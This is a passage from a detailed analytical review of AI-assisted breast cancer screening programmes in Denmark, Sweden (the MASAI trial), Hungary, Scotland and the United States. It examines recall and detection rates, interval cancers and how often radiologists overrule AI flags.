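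Vejborg gives no count of overrides in the other direction, where radiologists decide against recalling women the AI had flagged. A score above the limit means only that two radiologists will read the mammogram, not that the AI recommends recall. Radiologists recalled 6.65% of the women with these scores, but it would be misleading to count the other 93% as overrides.

Some of them did have a conspicuous mark from the AI. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* shows a 67-year-old woman whose examination had the top score of 10. The AI had marked calcium in an artery and scored the area 85 out of 100. Two radiologists recognised the calcium as harmless and did not recall her.

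### Before and after the AI

Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues (2024), in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared women aged 50 to 69 who attended in the 13 months before the programme began using the AI with those who attended in the first 11 months after. Vejborg co-wrote the paper, as did a founder of the company that makes the software.

The recall rate fell by 20.5% and the detection rate rose by 18%, but as with the Stockholm hospital's before-and-after figures, there was no control group screened over the same period. The first two columns of the table show the region's two previous screening rounds, calculated from RKKP's *Dansk Kvalitetsdatabase for Mammografiscreening Årsrapport 2024* (2024), the report of the national quality database that Vejborg chairs. The database also includes some women in their seventies who have had breast cancer,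 so these two columns are not exactly comparable with the others.

| | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 | Before AI, 2020–2021 | With AI, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 151,090 | 158,160 | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Recall rate | 2.15% | 2.46% | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Women with a false alarm | 1.52% | 1.80% | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Cancer detection rate | 0.64% | 0.66% | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| PPV of recall | 29.5% | 26.8% | 22.6% | 33.6% |
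| Share of cancers that were invasive | 87.5% | 84.2% | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Share of invasive cancers up to 1 cm | 34.1% | 37.9% | 36.6% | 44.9% |

The lighter reading workload is the only result that certainly came from the AI. Double reading of 58,246 mammograms takes 116,492 readings, and the programme avoided 38,977 of these by having only one radiologist read each examination the AI had cleared. The programme's main aim was to reduce the workload while keeping quality stable.

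### The fall in recalls

The recall rate with AI was the same as in 2018–2020, when the region had no AI. The year before the region adopted AI had more false alarms than either of the two previous rounds, so some of the improvement may have been a return to normal that would have happened without AI.

RKKP's report also has provisional, unaudited figures by calendar year, which allow a rough comparison with Denmark's four other regions. The comparison assumes that those regions did not change how they read mammograms in the same period. The Capital Region used AI for only the last six weeks of 2021.

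| | Capital Region, 2021 | Capital Region, 2022 | Other regions, 2021 | Other regions, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Cancer detection rate | 0.83% | 0.82% | 0.62% | 0.60% |
| Share of cancers in situ | 16% | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| Share of invasive cancers up to 1 cm | 39% | 42% | 35% | 38% |

Recalls fell only in the Capital Region, so a national trend can't explain the change. They fell further after the region raised the threshold, which also fits an effect of the AI, since more women then had only one human reader. The AI probably prevented some false alarms, but the benefit looks much smaller than 20.5% when measured against the region's own history.

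### More cancers, or longer waits?

Danish women should have a mammogram every two years, but the Capital Region had fallen behind. The median time since the previous screen was 845 days in the group screened before AI and 993 days in the group screened with AI. RKKP attributes the delays to the merger of two hospitals' breast radiology services, which involved moving and rebuilding, and partly to the introduction of the AI.

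A longer wait between screens gives tumours more time to grow large enough to see. The wait increased by 17.5% and the detection rate by 18%, so if detectable cancers accumulated in proportion to time, the delay alone would explain nearly the whole rise. This crude calculation probably overstates the effect of the delay, because the longer wait does not apply to women attending for the first time, and some tumours that grow during it cause symptoms and are diagnosed before the next screen.

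The calendar-year figures also point to the delay. In 2020, when the region invited 80% of returning women on time, it found cancer in 0.66% of those screened. In 2021, only 16% of invitations were on time and the detection rate was 0.83%, although the AI had barely started. The rate did not rise further in 2022. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 0.70% that Lauritzen and colleagues report for the period before AI. Their period began in October 2020 and they left out the older women, but this explains only part of the gap.

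Vejborg reports contrary evidence. Among women who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, the detection rate was 0.64% before the AI and 0.96% with it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Rates were also higher with the AI among women who had waited less or more time, but those differences could easily be due to chance. Women who had waited longer did not have more cancers than those who had waited less, either before the AI or with it.

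This comparison removes the direct effect of the delay, but the women in each band may have differed in other ways. By 2022, most women were waiting longer than 2.66 years, and the region had given priority to women with a history of breast cancer. Their share of all women screened was about the same in both periods, but they could have been concentrated among those with shorter waits.

If the AI raised detection, it must have done so mainly among the third of women whose mammograms two radiologists read with the AI's marks available, because in the cleared group it only reduced the number of readers from two to one. Lauritzen and colleagues made a single before-and-after comparison, which can't separate these effects. According to EMJ's *AI Enhances Screening Accuracy*, the team planned to measure separately the effects of sorting the mammograms, marking suspicious areas and having access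 to earlier images.

### What kind of cancers?

About half of the additional detections were cancers in situ, which rose from 10.5 to 16.8 per 10,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 59.1 to 65.6 per 10,000. Only the rise in cancers in situ is too large to be due to chance.

The delay is a poor explanation for the growing share of cancers in situ, because a longer wait gives more of them time to become invasive. The share fell slightly in the other regions between 2021 and 2022. Of the extra cancers detected, those in situ are therefore the most likely to be due to the AI. RKKP's report estimates that 30–50% of cancers in situ would become invasive without adequate surgery. Lauritzen said in RSNA's *AI Detects More Breast Cancers with Fewer False Positives* that more research was needed to make sure overdiagnosis did not increase.

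Lauritzen and colleagues also found more small invasive tumours. Some of this improvement probably had a cause that was not specific to Copenhagen, because the share of invasive tumours up to 1 cm rose by about three percentage points between 2021 and 2022 in both the Capital Region and the rest of Denmark. Without the rise elsewhere, the finding would be good evidence for the AI, since a longer wait should make tumours larger.

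The rise in PPV, from 22.6% to 33.6%, reflects the changes in both recalls and detection, so the weaknesses of those two comparisons apply to it too. The starting figure was unusually low, and the longer wait probably helped to raise the later one by making cancer more common among the women who attended. PPV with AI was still higher than in either of the two previous rounds, so recalls did not become less accurate as the workload fell.

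### Cancers that both the AI and the radiologist cleared

Radiologists caught 14 cancers in women the AI had cleared, but this count does not include cancers they missed. Lauritzen and colleagues followed women for at least 180 days. Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald, the US radiologists who wrote the accompanying editorial, considered this too short to assess missed cancers. EMJ reported that two-year follow-up data would be ready in November 2024. In her 2026 talk, Vejborg still listed interval cancers as the next step.

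As a first indication, RKKP's report shows that interval cancers in the first year after screening made up 11.6% of the cancers counted in the Capital Region in the screening round that began in October 2020, down from 13.3% in the round before. The share fell because screening found more cancers. The rate of interval cancers stayed at about 1.0 per 1,000 women with enough follow-up.

The unchanged rate is mildly reassuring, but only about half of those women had their mammograms read with AI, and the rate excludes the second year, when interval cancers are more common. It also combines women who had one human reader with those who had two. If single readers missed cancers that a second radiologist would have caught, the effect would show up in the interval cancers among the 53,438 cleared women, which the region has not reported separately.

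## Southern Sweden: a randomised trial of AI triage with radiologists making every recall decision

In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southern Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Only 172 women declined to take part. Random assignment avoided the problems with the comparisons in Copenhagen, where the women screened with AI had waited longer than those screened without it, and in Germany, where radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. Sixteen radiologists at one unit in Malmö read all the mammograms, and in both groups they alone decided whom to recall.

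### What the radiologists saw, and when

The trial used Transpara, the same product used in Copenhagen. Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Examinations that scored 10 made up 7.2% of the total.

The radiologists saw the score in their worklist before they looked at the images. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, explain that radiologists had instructions to read the examination without these marks and switch them on at the end. The second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, and either could refer a difficult case to a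 consensus meeting of two radiologists.

Hiding the marks let radiologists search the image unprompted, much as the delayed alert did in Germany, but the trial deliberately showed them the score to influence their decisions. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), which reported the trial's first results, says the aim was "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A radiologist who knows that one in 14 examinations in a group shows cancer will probably recall on weaker evidence than one who knows it is one in 5,000. The researchers hoped this would reduce missed cancers at high scores and false alarms at low ones. When radiologists in MASAI overrode the AI, they did so after the trial's design had already nudged them towards agreeing with it.

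The encouragement to recall was strongest for the roughly 1% of examinations that scored above 9.8, which the worklist labelled extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, describes recall as the default for this group.

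### How often they overruled the score

Lång and colleagues report recalls and cancers by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The table below splits score 10 into the extra-high-risk examinations and the rest, and combines scores 1 to 7, which each had 30 to 52 recalls and at most one cancer. A further 306 examinations had no score.

| AI score | Women screened | Recalled | Not recalled | Cancers | PPV of recall |
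|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, extra high risk | 490 | 189 (38.6%) | 301 | 136 | 72% |
| 10, other | 2,385 | 227 (9.5%) | 2,158 | 72 | 32% |
| 9 | 3,212 | 116 (3.6%) | 3,096 | 23 | 20% |
| 8 | 3,139 | 65 (2.1%) | 3,074 | 7 | 11% |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 (0.9%) | 30,205 | 6 | 2.3% |

The 301 extra-high-risk examinations are the clearest cases of radiologists dismissing an AI flag, because they had been told to recall such women by default and did not. The other 2,158 women with a score of 10 do not count as overrides because, as in Copenhagen, the score only brought in a second radiologist. In the full trial, the AI labelled 655 examinations as extra high risk and radiologists recalled 38.9% of the women, so they dismissed about 400 flags.

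Radiologists thus departed from the default about 61% of the time. Most of these flags may have been obvious false positives, such as calcium in an artery, or the radiologists may have interpreted the instruction loosely. Neither Lång and colleagues nor Hernström and colleagues report the reasons.

Recalling all 490 women by default would have added 301 recalls, raised the recall rate from 2.2% to 2.9%, and found only the extra cancers that the radiologists had dismissed. That would be about four cancers at the Norwegian rate for dismissed women, or about 12 at London's rate for dismissed AI flags. The true number could be higher, since these were the examinations that the AI rated most suspicious. Even if none of the 301 dismissed women had cancer, recalling all 490 would have given a PPV of 28%, the same as for the AI group's recalls as a whole and better than the control group's 25%. But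 that PPV counts 136 cancers that were found anyway, so it does not show that the radiologists should have followed the default more often.

Radiologists also recalled 259 women whom the AI had scored 1 to 7, which the trial classed as low risk. Six had cancer, or one for every 42 false alarms. These recalls accounted for 41% of the AI group's false alarms and 2.5% of its detected cancers. Radiologists found 2.0 cancers per 10,000 low-scoring women in MASAI, close to the 2.6 per 10,000 cleared women in Copenhagen, although the MASAI radiologists recalled about twice as large a share of such women.

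Some of the 259 low-score recalls may not have been disagreements about the image. Of the 440 recalls at scores 1 to 9, 114 were for a symptom the woman had reported, such as a lump, which the AI could not take into account. Lång and colleagues do not report how many of the 114 had low scores, so between 145 and 259 of the low-score recalls were based on the mammogram.

### Gaps in the override record

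The breakdown by score covers only about the first 80,000 women in the trial, and the researchers added it after the fact to describe the AI's performance. For the whole trial, Hernström and colleagues report a recall rate only for the extra-high-risk group. There are no published counts of how many flags the first radiologist, the second radiologist or the consensus meeting dismissed.

Neither paper reports how often the AI's marks changed a radiologist's mind, though the two-step reading could have shown this because each radiologist formed a view before switching the marks on. Hernström and colleagues show one case in which the AI marked a mass that turned out to be a 5 mm invasive cancer, but one example can't show how often such marks helped, or how often radiologists rejected a correct one.

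The researchers did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms during the trial, so nobody can yet compare how radiologists treat examinations with the same score, such as 10, when they know the score and when they don't. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team is now scoring the control examinations to make this comparison.

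### Fewer readings and more cancers

The outcomes for the two groups as a whole are much better documented.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Women with a false alarm | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
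| PPV of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and consensus meetings were about as common in both groups. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but they estimated from the first 80,000 women's results that AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 examinations an hour. The saving in time is probably smaller than 44%, because the AI removed readings of lower-scoring examinations, which radiologists in Germany read much faster than high-scoring ones.

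The cancer detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers than the control group, so it had only seven more false alarms. The increase in detection was far larger than the 4% in Stockholm, where radiologists saw the AI's output only at the consensus panel. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the software or from giving radiologists the AI's information while they read.

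In the 2023 analysis, the increase had been only 20%. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have become used to reading with the AI and perhaps trusted it more after seeing its flags confirmed. There is little support for this in the override figures, because radiologists were hardly more willing to accept the AI's strongest flags later on. They recalled 38.6% of the first 490 women with an extra-high-risk label and about 40% of the 165 who came later. The larger increase among the later women could easily be due to chance.

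### Non-inferiority and the 12% reduction

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, because extra detections at screening matter most if they prevent cancers from appearing later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

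MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. The researchers were prepared to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, or about one more for every 2,800 women screened, in view of the reduction in workload. To pass, the whole confidence interval had to lie below a ratio of 1.20, and it narrowly did. By the usual formula, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20.

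The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with the AI workflow to 18% more. The whole interval would have to lie below 1.00 to show that the AI workflow was better. The p-value was 0.41, so if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about four trials out of ten. The gap was 11 cancers, and the difference between two groups of this size typically varies by about 13 through chance alone.

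The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the trial did not demonstrate that the AI was the reason. Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (2026) quotes the researchers as writing that the study "was not powered to show superiority". A trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have a good chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. Many accounts nevertheless treat the 12% as an effect of the AI. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries the Lancet's press text, reports that AI-supported mammography "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the reduction clinically relevant.

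The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than 2 cm or more advanced (38 against 48), and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These categories overlap heavily, and even the largest difference could be due to chance.

The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031), but finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if just as many appear between screening rounds. With 93 interval cancers, the same number as the control group, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detections already reported in 2025.

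The interval cancers could also be used to estimate how many of the dismissed flags were mistakes, but the published abstract gives only totals for each group, which allow only a rough upper limit. If radiologists recalled women with a score of 10 at the same rate throughout the trial, they did not recall about 3,250 of them. Even if all 82 interval cancers had occurred in this group, they would have affected 2.5% of these women.

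A more realistic guess uses studies of old mammograms, cited by Lång and colleagues, in which the same version of the AI gave 45% of interval cancers a score of 10. If the same share held in the trial, 37 interval cancers would have followed a score of 10, or about 1.1% of the unrecalled women with that score. That is nearly three times the rate among women Norwegian panels dismissed. The estimate is probably too high, because readers in those studies had no AI to alert them. Lång told Allegretto that the team is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier mammogram.

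### What randomisation settles

Women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support, so the two groups should have differed only by chance before the readings began. Their ages and reasons for screening were almost identical. The higher detection rate is therefore good evidence for the whole arrangement, in a way that the German and Danish figures are not. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group to take, so keener readers could not choose the AI group.

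However, the trial changed several things at once. In the AI group, radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks, recalled the top 1% by default, and could overrule the AI on every examination. Most examinations also had one reader instead of two. Any of these could have helped or harmed without changing which group did better overall. If 30 of the roughly 400 women dismissed despite an extra-high-risk label had had a cancer that assessment would have found, the trial would still have found far more cancers in the AI group than in the control group.

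The trial's design doesn't support Lång and colleagues' claim that the unchanged false-positive rate shows the importance of leaving the final decision to radiologists. The dismissals kept recalls down, since recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have raised the recall rate from 2.2% to 8.3%. But nobody knows how many cancer diagnoses the dismissals delayed, so the trial can't show whether they did more good than harm.

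They also conclude from the false-positive rate that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias. But that rate is evidence only about radiologists who follow a flag too readily. A radiologist who trusts a low score too much will miss a cancer, which does not raise the false-positive rate. The total could also stay the same while false positives rose at high scores and fell at low ones, which is the shift the design was meant to produce.

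Testing the effect of overrides would require randomising them. For example, a programme could automatically recall a random half of the women with extra-high-risk scores and let radiologists decide on the rest. Assessment would show within weeks how many more cancers the automatic recalls found and how many more false alarms they caused. A trial the size of MASAI would involve about 200 additional recalls.

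At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial did not test screening without one. Jessie Gommers, the 2026 paper's first author, says in ecancer's report that the study therefore does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. For the same reason, the study provides no direct evidence that a radiologist is needed at every AI risk score.

### One region, one product and experienced readers

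Lång and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one AI product on one make of X-ray machine in one part of Sweden. They expect differences between AI systems to matter less than differences between radiologists, and they are storing the trial's mammograms so that others can test newer software on them. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, says in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval* (Hall, 2026) that the product has performed well in other populations.

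Other programmes may find it harder to match the trial's radiologists than its software. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience, and the control group's recall rate of 1.9% was less than half the rate in Norway or London. Radiologists used to recalling so few women may dismiss AI flags that colleagues elsewhere would uphold. Less experienced readers tend to recall more women without cancer, and Lång and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply where most readers are less experienced. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone in the trial, which excluded one of the 16. The researchers think this rule had little effect on the comparison, but say that programmes will probably need to reconsider what qualifies a radiologist to read alone with AI.

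According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. These regions will need to monitor whether radiologists keep questioning the AI after years of using it. Lång and colleagues warned in 2023 that good results could encourage over-reliance.

### Would the extra cancers have caused harm?

The 2023 results raised a concern about overdiagnosis, because the AI group had 60 cancers in situ and the control group 38. Stephen Duffy, a cancer screening specialist at Queen Mary University of London, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial on AI-supported mammography* that a breakdown by grade and biological subtype would have helped. He said a similar mix in the two groups would give less reason to worry.

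In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported the types of cancer detected in each group. Each group had three low-grade ductal carcinomas in situ, the kind least likely to become dangerous. The AI group had 12 more high-grade and nine more intermediate-grade cases than the control group, and the researchers accept that the intermediate-grade ones could add to overdiagnosis. The AI group also had 53 more invasive cancers, including 21 more of the subtypes with a poorer outlook.

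This answer is good for cancers in situ but weaker for invasive cancers, because 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I cancers, which usually grow slowly. Some of these might never have troubled the women who had them, although screening can also usefully catch a cancer while it is still small and grade I.

Over the two years, the AI group had 420 cancers in total, including interval cancers, and the control group had 355. Randomised groups of the same size should develop about the same number, so apart from some contribution from chance, the 65 extra cancers would otherwise have appeared after the two years or not at all. If most of them were early detections, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group in later screening rounds. Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study the next round.

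## Hungary and the United States: a further human review when the AI disagrees with a negative reading

In the extra-reader design, which Aberdeen used, radiologists first finish their ordinary reading, including any arbitration. If they clear a woman whom the AI flags, another clinician looks at the areas it marked and decides whether to recall her. In Malmö, by contrast, radiologists knew the AI's score before they opened a mammogram, and in Germany the alert went back to the radiologist who had just called the mammogram normal.

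The extra review happens after the ordinary reading, so any cancer it finds is one the ordinary reading missed. This makes the AI's contribution easy to count, because nobody has to guess whether another reader would have caught the cancer.

### Hungary: two pilots and live use

MaMMa Klinika, a Hungarian screening provider with four sites, invites women aged 45 to 65 every two years and also screens women who come without an invitation. In 2021 it began using Mia, the AI product that Sharma and colleagues had tested on old mammograms, as an extra reader. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports the results in three phases.

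| | First pilot | Extended pilot | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April–September 2021 | April–December 2021 | July 2022–January 2023 |
| Sites | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Women screened | 3,746 | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| Sent for extra review | 396 (10.6%) | 1,024 (11.2%) | 1,186 (7.4%) |
| Flags dismissed | 390 (98.5%) | 1,002 (97.9%) | 1,138 (96.0%) |
| Additional recalls | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Additional cancers | 6 | 13 | 11 |
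| Additional cancers per 1,000 women | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| PPV of additional recalls | 100% | 59% | 23% |

The extended pilot includes the women from the first pilot, so only the last two columns can be added together. Those columns cover 25,065 women, with 2,210 extra reviews, 70 additional recalls and 24 additional cancers detected, 7% more than double reading alone found. Of the 18 cancers whose type was known, 15 were invasive.

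One senior radiologist reviewed the flags in the first pilot. In the extended pilot, three reviewers read every flagged examination independently, and one of them made the decision after seeing all three opinions. In live use, each flag went to one of the three, whose decision was final. The reviewers each read about 25,000 mammograms a year, roughly twice as many as their colleagues, so the women they recalled were identified by unusually experienced readers as well as by the AI.

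Ng and colleagues conclude that the design finds more cancers "with minimal to no unnecessary recalls". The "no" comes from the first pilot, where all six recalled women had cancer. Live use produced 37 false alarms for 11 cancers, a slightly better ratio than ordinary double reading at the same sites, which produced 990 false alarms for 238 cancers.

The reviews found half as many additional cancers per 1,000 women in live use as in the extended pilot. MaMMa Klinika had moved to a stricter operating point to keep the workload manageable, but this explains little of the fall. If both periods had used an even stricter setting, the reviews would have found 1.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the pilot and 0.6 in live use. One reviewer may miss cancers that three would find, or double reading may have left fewer cancers to find. The difference could also be chance, because the reviews found only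 13 cancers in the pilot and 11 in live use.

### Recalls just above the threshold

In live use, the stricter setting would have kept 457 of the 1,186 flags. Reviewers recalled 24 women from those flags and found ten cancers. They also recalled 24 women from the other 729 flags, but found only one cancer.

The reviewers chose equal numbers of women from the two groups, and the AI's score separated the groups far better than the reviewers had. Mia mainly gives a recommendation to recall or not, with outlines of suspicious areas. A reviewer who knew that a flag had barely crossed the threshold might have dismissed it more readily and looked longer at the others. Warren and colleagues' proposal to show arbitrators a confidence value fits this result, although nobody has tested whether Hungarian reviewers would have used one sensibly.

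The limited follow-up of dismissed flags remains the study's main weakness. Ng and colleagues had only two to nine months of follow-up and no information on interval cancers. They count ten known cancers that neither double reading nor the extra review found, but do not explain how these were discovered or whether reviewers had dismissed an AI flag on them. The published sensitivity of 98% in live use therefore excludes most of the cancers that would normally count against a programme. The last women in the study were due for another mammogram in early 2025, but as of early December 2026 the team does not appear to have published what happened to the women whose 2,140 flags were dismissed.

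### Aberdeen repeats the design

The Aberdeen evaluation used a later version of the same software in the same role, and its reviewers dismissed 96% of the flags, the same share as the Hungarian reviewers in live use. They did so despite instructions to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with clearly suspicious ones. De Vries and colleagues had two or three senior readers review each flag while a colleague timed them with a stopwatch.

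The panel recalled seven of the 848 women whose reviews took up to 30 seconds (0.8%), and five of the 16 whose reviews took more than two minutes (31%). Three of the 11 additional cancers came from the short reviews, which suggests that these reviews were not simply careless. An experienced reader can recognise an unchanged scar, a calcified artery or an obvious tumour in a few seconds. The three-year follow-up is needed to establish whether the quick dismissals included missed cancers.

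### In the United States, the reviewer is the second reader

In Hungary and Scotland, at least two people have read a mammogram before the reviewer sees it. In the United States, usually only one radiologist has read it, often a generalist. The American reviewer acts as a second reader does in Europe, but only for the examinations that the AI selects. Extra cancers should be easier to find in the United States, because nobody has yet checked for the ones that any second reader would catch.

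An early American version ran in one community practice from July 2021 to June 2022. Kim, Holt and colleagues (2024) describe it in a conference poster, *AI Driven Safeguard Review Process Helps Detect Aggressive Breast Cancers*. The AI flagged 2,296 of 40,532 examinations that the first radiologist had not recalled. A breast imaging specialist reviewed them, dismissed 94%, and took the other 130 back to the first radiologist as possible misses. This led to 41 cancer diagnoses, on top of 219 from ordinary reading. Nine of the 41 were aggressive by the researchers' definition, about the same proportion as among the other cancers.

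The larger test is the ASSURE study, which covers 96 radiologists at 109 sites in California, Delaware, Maryland and New York. In *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) compared examinations from before and after the sites introduced software from the company DeepHealth. All the examinations used tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays taken from several angles into images of thin slices of the breast.

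The first radiologist saw the AI's marks and its four-level rating of suspicion while reading. If that radiologist cleared an examination that the AI had scored above a set threshold, the software sent it to a breast imaging specialist for what the company calls a safeguard review. The practice's leaders chose these specialists for their experience and performance record. A specialist who found the examination suspicious discussed it with the first radiologist, who then made the final decision.

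In the American arrangement, a flag therefore led to a recall only if both the specialist and the radiologist who had first cleared the woman accepted it. In Hungary's live phase, the reviewer alone could order the recall. The American specialist had less power to overturn a negative reading, and a recall required the first radiologist to admit an error to a colleague.

| | Before AI | With AI | Relative change (95% confidence interval) |
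|---|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2021–May 2022 | August–December 2022 | |
| Examinations | 370,692 | 208,891 | |
| Cancer detection rate | 4.6 per 1,000 | 5.6 per 1,000 | +21.6% (12.9% to 31.0%) |
| Recall rate | 10.6% | 11.1% | +5.7% (4.1% to 7.3%) |
| PPV of recall | 4.4% | 5.0% | +15.0% (7.0% to 23.7%) |

The safeguard review covered 16,763 examinations, or 8.0% of those read with AI. Louis and colleagues do not report in their main results how often the review changed the first radiologist's decision, which is the most important figure for judging the overrides.

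The totals allow only a rough estimate. At the earlier rates, the radiologists would have recalled about 22,030 of the women screened with AI and found about 960 cancers. They recalled 1,250 more women than that and found 207 more cancers. If all the additional recalls came from the safeguard review, it changed the decision in about 7.5% of cases. But the marks shown during the first reading could also have added or prevented recalls, and Louis and colleagues say they could not separate the effects of the marks and the review.

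### How many reviews it takes to find a cancer

| Deployment | Extra reviews | Additional cancers | Cancers per 1,000 reviews | Reviews per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, extended pilot | 1,024 | 13 | 13 | 79 |
| Hungary, live use | 1,186 | 11 | 9 | 108 |
| Hungary, live use recalculated at a stricter setting | 457 | 10 | 22 | 46 |
| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 11 | 8 | 122 |
| US community practice | 2,296 | 41 | 18 | 56 |
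| ASSURE | 16,763 | about 207 | about 12 | about 81 |

The ASSURE row attributes every additional cancer to the review, including any that the first radiologist found thanks to the AI's marks, so it probably overstates the review's contribution. The community practice's figure isolates that contribution better, and its yield was about twice that of live use in Hungary or Aberdeen. A higher yield is expected where only one person has read the mammogram, but the practice's AI also flagged a smaller share of examinations, and a stricter threshold raises the yield by itself.

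A reanalysis of the ASSURE deployment, led by DeepHealth's Matthew McCabe, is further evidence that the American reviewer stands in for a second reader. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that with AI, cancer detection by 60 general radiologists rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 examinations after adjustment. Detection by 35 breast imaging specialists, who found 4.76 per 1,000 with AI, showed no statistically significant change. The safeguard reviewer has more training than a generalist but is a specialist's peer.

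The generalists' recall rate also rose, from 9.1% to 10.4%. Their additional recalls had a PPV of about 9%, above their usual 3.4%, but still included about ten false alarms for each additional cancer.

### Why the design cannot remove a recall

Nobody consults the AI about women whom the first readers recall, so a negative AI result cannot prevent a false alarm. In Hungary's live phase, double reading led to false alarms for 990 women, all of whom would have been recalled regardless of the AI's output, and the extra review added 37 more. In Stockholm, by contrast, the panel saw the AI's output for every flagged woman and could use a negative result as a reason to dismiss a radiologist's suspicion.

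The PPV can still rise if the additional recalls find cancer more often than the existing ones. In Hungary's live phase, it rose from 19.4% to 19.5%. ASSURE is a partial exception to the rule, since the first radiologist also saw the AI's rating and might have dropped a suspicion because of it.

The same restriction makes a wrong dismissal less harmful than it is when the AI replaces a reader. If a Hungarian reviewer dismisses a correct flag, the woman loses a chance of earlier diagnosis but is no worse off than under ordinary double reading. This holds only if the first readers stay as careful as before, which is as uncertain here as with the German alerts. De Vries and colleagues suggest that taking part in a study may even have made the readers in Aberdeen more careful.

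To reduce recalls, a programme has to change the first reading as well. De Vries and colleagues simulated keeping the extra review and also having the AI replace the second reader whenever the AI and the first reader both saw nothing suspicious. As in Copenhagen, having one fewer reader removed some recalls. The simulated recall rate was 0.8% lower than under ordinary double reading, even with the 55 recalls that the extra review added.

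### The cost in readers' time

Ng and colleagues put the additional reading at 4–6% of the total workload. The 4% figure matches live use. The 6% figure counts one reading per flag, but three people read every flag in the extended pilot, which would have added about 17%. The number of reviewers also affects how much reading Aberdeen's combined arrangement would save. It would cut readings by 31% with one reviewer per flag, 25% with two and 19% with three.

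In ASSURE, the reviews increased the number of readings by 8%, and specialists also spent time discussing cases with the first radiologist. Louis and colleagues compare this favourably with having a second radiologist read every case, which they say would raise detection by 11%, citing a 2004 report from one clinic. On that estimate, full double reading would take about 2,000 additional readings to find each additional cancer, compared with about 81 when the AI selects the cases. The 11% may be out of date, but the true figure would have to be more than 20 times higher to reverse the comparison.

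Simone Schiaffino and Andrea Cozzi, who wrote the editorial on the reanalysis by radiologist type, nevertheless raised concerns about the safeguard review's efficiency, according to Hall. Their concern is justified where specialists are scarce, because the review takes up specialists' time. The Hungarian figures suggest the stricter setting as a remedy. In live use, reviewers would have had 61% fewer examinations to read but would have lost one cancer in 11.

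### What ASSURE's comparison leaves uncertain

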